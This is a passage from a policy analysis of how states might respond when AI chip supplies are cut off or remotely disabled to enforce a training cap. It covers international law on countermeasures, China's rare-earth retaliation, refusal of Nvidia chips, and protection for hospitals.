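The United States has withheld whole F-35s from one buyer, Turkey, which had ordered about 100 and was helping to build them when it bought a Russian air defence system, the S-400. Washington feared that the system would help Russia learn how to detect the aircraft. It warned Turkey repeatedly, expelled it from the programme in 2019 and kept the jets that Turkey had already paid for. Turkey still kept the S-400 for at least the next several years. This case should have been easier than most, because Turkey was an ally, the demand was specific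 and the threat was public. Its failure is a reason not to expect too much from the 46% success rate among friends.

### Many sanctions and few shut-offs

The sanctions studies have enough cases to show patterns, but each case mixes economic pressure with diplomacy, military threats and events inside the target country. They suggest that withholding supply fails more often than it works when the target is asked for a major concession, and that it works least well against rivals. They can't be used to estimate a success rate for an AI agreement. Hardly any of the targets had agreed to the rule in advance and accepted inspectors to check compliance, conditions that might make a cut-off more effective.

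Shut-offs leave much less doubt about cause and effect than sanctions do, since a harvester that won't start has plainly been locked. But only a handful of cases are documented, and people tend to hear about the dramatic ones. No enforcer in the cases described here both warned a state that it would lose its equipment if it broke a treaty and restored the equipment when the state complied. The cases are evidence that remote control can stop a machine or a service quickly, but nobody has yet tested whether the prospect of a shut-off would make a government keep its commitments.

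## Retaliation and the move to independent supply

A government that loses its chips, or its supply of new ones, will look for a way to retaliate. How much sympathy it gets from other states depends partly on whether they think the enforcer acted lawfully.

### What international law allows

Refusing to sell a product is usually retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal duty. No state has a general right to buy another's chips. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the general ban on intervening in another state's affairs. But the embargo broke a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries, and a chip embargo could break similar trade commitments. World Trade Organization rules forbid most export bans, with an exception for essential security interests.

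A supply assurance also limits the supplier. A government that has made a binding promise to keep delivering breaks that promise if it stops, unless the terms allow a cut-off.

Disabling chips that the buyer already owns is harder to defend. Governments disagree about whether switching off computers in another country, without damaging them, violates its sovereignty. France has said that it can, while Britain has denied that a separate rule of sovereignty exists for cyberspace. If France is right, the enforcer would have to justify the shut-off as a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking international law.

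The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the tests for countermeasures in 2001:

- Prior breach: the target must have broken a legal duty that it owed to the enforcer.
- Notice: the enforcer must call on the target to comply, announce the measure and offer to negotiate. In an urgent case it may act before the announcement and the offer.
- Proportion: the measure must be commensurate with the injury.
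- Reversibility: the enforcer should choose a measure that it can undo, and must end it when the target complies.

The table applies them to the state in the earlier example, with its monthly deliveries and its forbidden five-month run.

| Test | Stopping deliveries despite a supply assurance | Disabling chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Prior breach | Requires a binding commitment | Requires a binding commitment |
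| Notice | A month's notice lets one more delivery through | A month's notice lets the state finish a fifth of the run |
| Proportion | Easy to adjust, one delivery at a time | Doubtful if the lock also stops hospitals and banks |
| Reversibility | Deliveries can resume, but the state has fewer chips in the meantime | Chips restart with a new licence, but harm to patients may be permanent |

States cannot lawfully take countermeasures over AI safety for now, because countermeasures require a prior breach and a voluntary pledge creates no legal duty to breach. If one member breached a binding treaty, every other member could probably claim an injury. The commission treats disarmament treaties as a special case in which one state's breach injures all the others, and a training cap looks similar. An enforcer that misread the evidence would be breaking the law, even if the mistake was honest.

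Proportionality could be the hardest legal requirement for a remote lock to meet. In 1992, after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia diverted 80% to 90% of the Danube's water along a shared stretch of the river. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had broken the dam treaty, but that diverting so much of the water was disproportionate. A court might also find it disproportionate to shut down all of a country's data centres over one training run.

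The buyer could avoid most of this dispute by agreeing to the lock beforehand. If a treaty provides for disabling a member's chips after a confirmed breach, doing so merely carries out the treaty. A sales contract is a weaker justification because it binds the company that bought the chips, not its government.

### Withholding something in return

A state that depends on its suppliers may also supply something they need. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in products such as strong magnets. In 2025 it used its control over this supply to retaliate against American export controls.

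On September 29, 2025, the United States extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by those companies. Ten days later, China announced its broadest controls yet on rare earths and battery materials. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a Chinese spokesman presented the measures as a response to the new American rule and to the risk of diversion. The controls also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology, much as American chip rules cover some foreign goods made with American technology.

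Both sides backed down within weeks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms, under which China suspended its October controls and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year from November 10, after the rule had lasted six weeks. The law firm Wiley's *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal* describes one suspension as made in exchange for the other.

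China kept some of its leverage. The White House announced the "de facto removal" of Chinese mineral controls going back to 2023, but Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that exporters still need case-by-case licences for seven rare earths under a rule from April 2025. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, go into magnets for electric cars and missiles. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended its suspension of the October controls, which was due to end in November 2026, by only two months.

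China did the same with gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers use. It had banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. The ban is on hold until January 27, 2027, but sales to American military users remain forbidden, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). These short extensions work rather like short operating licences, since the ban returns if China does nothing.

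Few other states could copy this, because few dominate a material that their suppliers can't replace. The case was also a trade dispute in which neither side had broken a safety commitment, but it is still good evidence that a great power will respond to a refusal to supply by withholding supplies of its own. No government has yet had its AI chips disabled, so we can only infer that disablement would provoke the same response. Retaliation would probably come sooner, because the losses would start at once.

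China may soon be able to withhold AI as well. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. The full draft, which also covers solar power and biomedicine, would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Banned exports would include models trained on the most sensitive national data, while designs for certain stacked AI chips would be restricted.

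A model's core technology would fall under the restrictions if it met any one of three conditions, which Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), lists:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it, 100 times the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

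Most foreign users would notice little change. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts access over the internet and anything already public in open-source releases or papers. Rong notes that the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt, even though both models exceed two trillion weights. The closed model ERNIE 5.0 would not be exempt, so a foreign bank could use it online but might need Chinese approval to run its own copy.

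The draft is therefore a weak means of retaliation as it stands, and the commerce ministry says it targets no country. But Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If they imposed such limits, a state that had lost access to American models would have worse alternatives. China could also use the list to join an embargo on a third country that broke an AI agreement.

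### Refusing to buy

The target can also refuse the supply before anyone withholds it. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for both was "mature", as Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reports.

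Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and nobody has shown that the H20 contained a lock. American lawmakers had so far only proposed location checks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) notes that the dispute began weeks after the Trump administration had allowed H20 sales again. Chinese officials then reportedly urged companies to avoid the chip.

China's suspicion may have been sincere, or it may have been a convenient reason to favour its own chipmakers. Either way, a proposal in Congress was enough to start the dispute. A wary government would have a much better reason to refuse chips that a foreign power really could disable.

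China has since refused chips on a much larger scale. Washington cleared roughly ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September 2026, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). A limited number had got through. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received some, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

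By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile was equal to about a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute. Chinese technology firms wanted the chips, but the government did not want to rely more on American technology. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

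A supplier gains no leverage from chips that go unsold. China's government has accepted a shortage now so that a later cut-off will hurt less, which lowers D, the violator's loss in the deterrence condition. The same choice would be much harder on smaller countries that have no domestic supplier like Huawei. The two disputes also suggest that a buyer may refuse ordinary chips because it fears dependence, and chips with locks because it fears sabotage as well.

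### Leaving the agreement

A member that loses the benefits of an agreement may stop honoring its own commitments. North Korea restarted its reactor and left the NPT within three months of the decision to suspend its oil deliveries. Iran responded more slowly. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then exceeded them one after another, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the inspectors' cameras. This gradual exit gave the two sides a chance to settle at each stage, but they never reached a settlement that restored the deal.

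A remote lock would give an angry government less to gain by leaving the agreement, because its chips would stay locked, though no case exists to test this. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state able to make its own chips could still leave gradually by producing chips without controls, which would give the other parties time to react. A state that couldn't make chips would have to negotiate or break the lock. It might also expel the inspectors to keep them from watching its engineers try to break it.

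### Cyber and physical attack

Refusing supply has contributed to a war before. In July 1941, after Japanese troops entered southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and soon stopped selling it oil. Japan got about 80% of its oil from the United States and had enough in storage for perhaps two years. Its leaders could accept American demands, which included leaving China, or seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies while their navy still had fuel. They attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

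The stockpile gave Japan time to prepare, but it also set a deadline. A chip embargo could create a similar deadline if governments came to see AI as decisive. However, today's armed forces need oil far more than AI chips, and nuclear weapons make attacking a great power much more dangerous than it was then. Aarne and Petrie warn that a militarily strong state that is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its strength before losing it. An embargo makes the target fall behind slowly, giving it both time and a motive to act first.

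The closest precedent for retaliation against remote disablement is Iran's response to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged its uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Between late 2011 and 2013, hackers working for Iranian companies overloaded the websites of 46 American financial institutions, according to a US indictment. American officials saw the attacks as retaliation, but sanctions on Iran were tightening in the same years, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Stuxnet also differs from an operating licence, which the buyer has agreed to, because it was secret and physically damaged the machines.

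A licensing system would be an obvious target for a violator's hackers, who could try to steal the signing keys or knock out the authoriser. If the authoriser stayed down, everyone's licences would run out within a week, and every member whose chips had the same lock would suffer the same penalty as the violator. Petrie's proposal to keep backup keys in several countries would help if the backups could start issuing licences within days.

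A shut-off is therefore more likely than an embargo to provoke a cyberattack within days, while an embargo leaves more time for a military plan. This judgement rests on very few cases, none involving AI chips. If a shut-off disabled hospitals, the government might also claim that it had suffered an armed attack and could defend itself by force. Most lawyers would reject that claim if the chips had stopped only because their authorisation had expired, but the government might act on it anyway.

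### Building independent supply

Reducing dependence takes longer than any of these responses, and both allies and rivals do it. In June 2026, the European Commission presented a package of technology sovereignty rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems, according to Chavez.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, a central part of the package, would sort cloud and AI services into four levels. The lowest would require the infrastructure to be in the EU, and the highest would require the whole supply chain to be free of outside control. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work and sometimes replace a foreign provider with a European one.

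Chavez doubts that this would remove the switch. A cloud company with European owners may still run on American chips, models and updates, which Washington could cut off. This objection is good for the lower levels but weaker for the top level. Few services could meet the top standard soon, though, because nobody in Europe makes a full replacement for Nvidia's chips at scale.

Critics of these tools argue that using them weakens them. Chavez writes that each visible cut-off gives America's partners another reason to replace its technology, and that some will turn to Chinese suppliers. CSIS expects built-in enforcement to have the same effect. It cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the F-35 partly because they worried about American control through its software, although rising costs mattered too. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining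 chip* (2026) puts more blame on unpredictability. The United States has dropped one set of chip rules, relaxed another and debated stricter ones within about a year, so its allies can hardly plan around its policy.

A buyer can decide whether to leave by comparing the cost of making its own chips with the losses it risks by staying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that producing its own chips would make a country immune to foreign pressure but cost an extra $10 billion a year, because the chips would be worse and more expensive. A supply cut-off would cost it $100 billion, and a remote shut-off would cost it $300 billion because it would also lose the chips in use.

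| Threat | Loss | Yearly chance above which independence pays |
|---|---|---|
| Supply cut-off | $100 billion | 10% |
| Remote shut-off | $300 billion | 3.3% |

Suppose the country first estimates a 3% yearly chance that the enforcer will act against it, and doubles that estimate each time it sees the enforcer act against somebody else. If it fears only a supply cut-off, it will start building its own supply after the second case, when its estimate reaches 12%. If its chips contain locks, it will start after the first. A lock therefore needs a much more reliable promise behind it, or buyers will leave after its first use.

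Building an independent supply is slow, however. Kellerman describes the EU Chips Act, which commits €43 billion to raising Europe's share of world chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030. That is not much more than TSMC alone invested in 2025. Forecasts put Europe's share at 11.7% in 2030, a gain of about a sixth of the planned increase, and the EU's auditors called for "an urgent reality check". China started earlier and has spent far more, yet Huawei will produce only a small fraction of Nvidia's compute this year.

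A supplier can keep its leverage for years after using it, as China has with rare earths. In 2010, during a dispute over Japan's arrest of a fishing captain, China reportedly stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. Japan then financed an Australian producer, built up reserves and found ways to use less. China's share of Japan's supply fell from about 90% to about 60% over the next decade or so. That was a large loss for China, but in 2025 it could still use rare earths to get an American rule suspended.

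The first few uses of a chip cut-off would therefore probably still hurt. Kellerman warns about a later period, when China may be able to sell other countries good alternatives to Nvidia and ASML products. Suppliers would then lose their leverage even over countries that had built nothing themselves. Suppliers can slow this down by keeping cut-offs rare and explaining them well, but they can't stop it, because China would be building its own industry anyway.

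### Hospitals on the same chips

Retaliation would be easier to justify if patients had died because an enforcer stopped a training run. The people most at risk may have no connection to the violation, and some may live in other countries that rent computing from the violator. The enforcer has no excuse under international law for harming those countries, because they have not breached any obligation.

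Chavez proposes that AI systems an ally or partner needs for health care and other essential public services should keep running even in a full cut-off. The enforcer could slow the service before cutting it off, and could supervise a handover to another provider. It should skip the usual notice only in a narrowly defined emergency. These proposals are for trusted partners, but the same protection would make sense for the public in a state that had broken its cap.

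A protected minimum is hard to design because the chips left running for essential services could also be used for training. If those services use 5% of the example state's 100,000 chips, the enforcer would leave 5,000 running. Moving the forbidden run to those chips would lengthen it from five months to about eight years, but they could still reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days. Slowing every chip to 5% of its speed would have much the same result, and the government would decide whether the hospitals or the engineers got the remaining compute.

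The small clusters that Aarne and Petrie would always let run could serve as a safer minimum. They would have slow outside connections and be no larger than roughly what a malicious group could obtain anyway. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would fit that idea. Such a cluster has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. It could therefore handle most hospital software, but it would be far too slow to threaten the cap. The connections must be slow because the state could otherwise link 312 of these clusters and have nearly all its 5,000 chips working together again.

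An embargo on new chips spares hospitals at first but may hurt them later. As the stock of chips shrinks, a government that broke its promise so it could train a large model will probably give that training priority over hospitals. Suppliers could exempt hospitals, as many sanctions exempt food and medicine. But banks have often refused permitted payments to sanctioned countries for fear of penalties, and chip sellers might be just as cautious. The government could also take the exempted chips for its own project. Suppliers could reduce that risk by selling hospitals chips that work only in small clusters.
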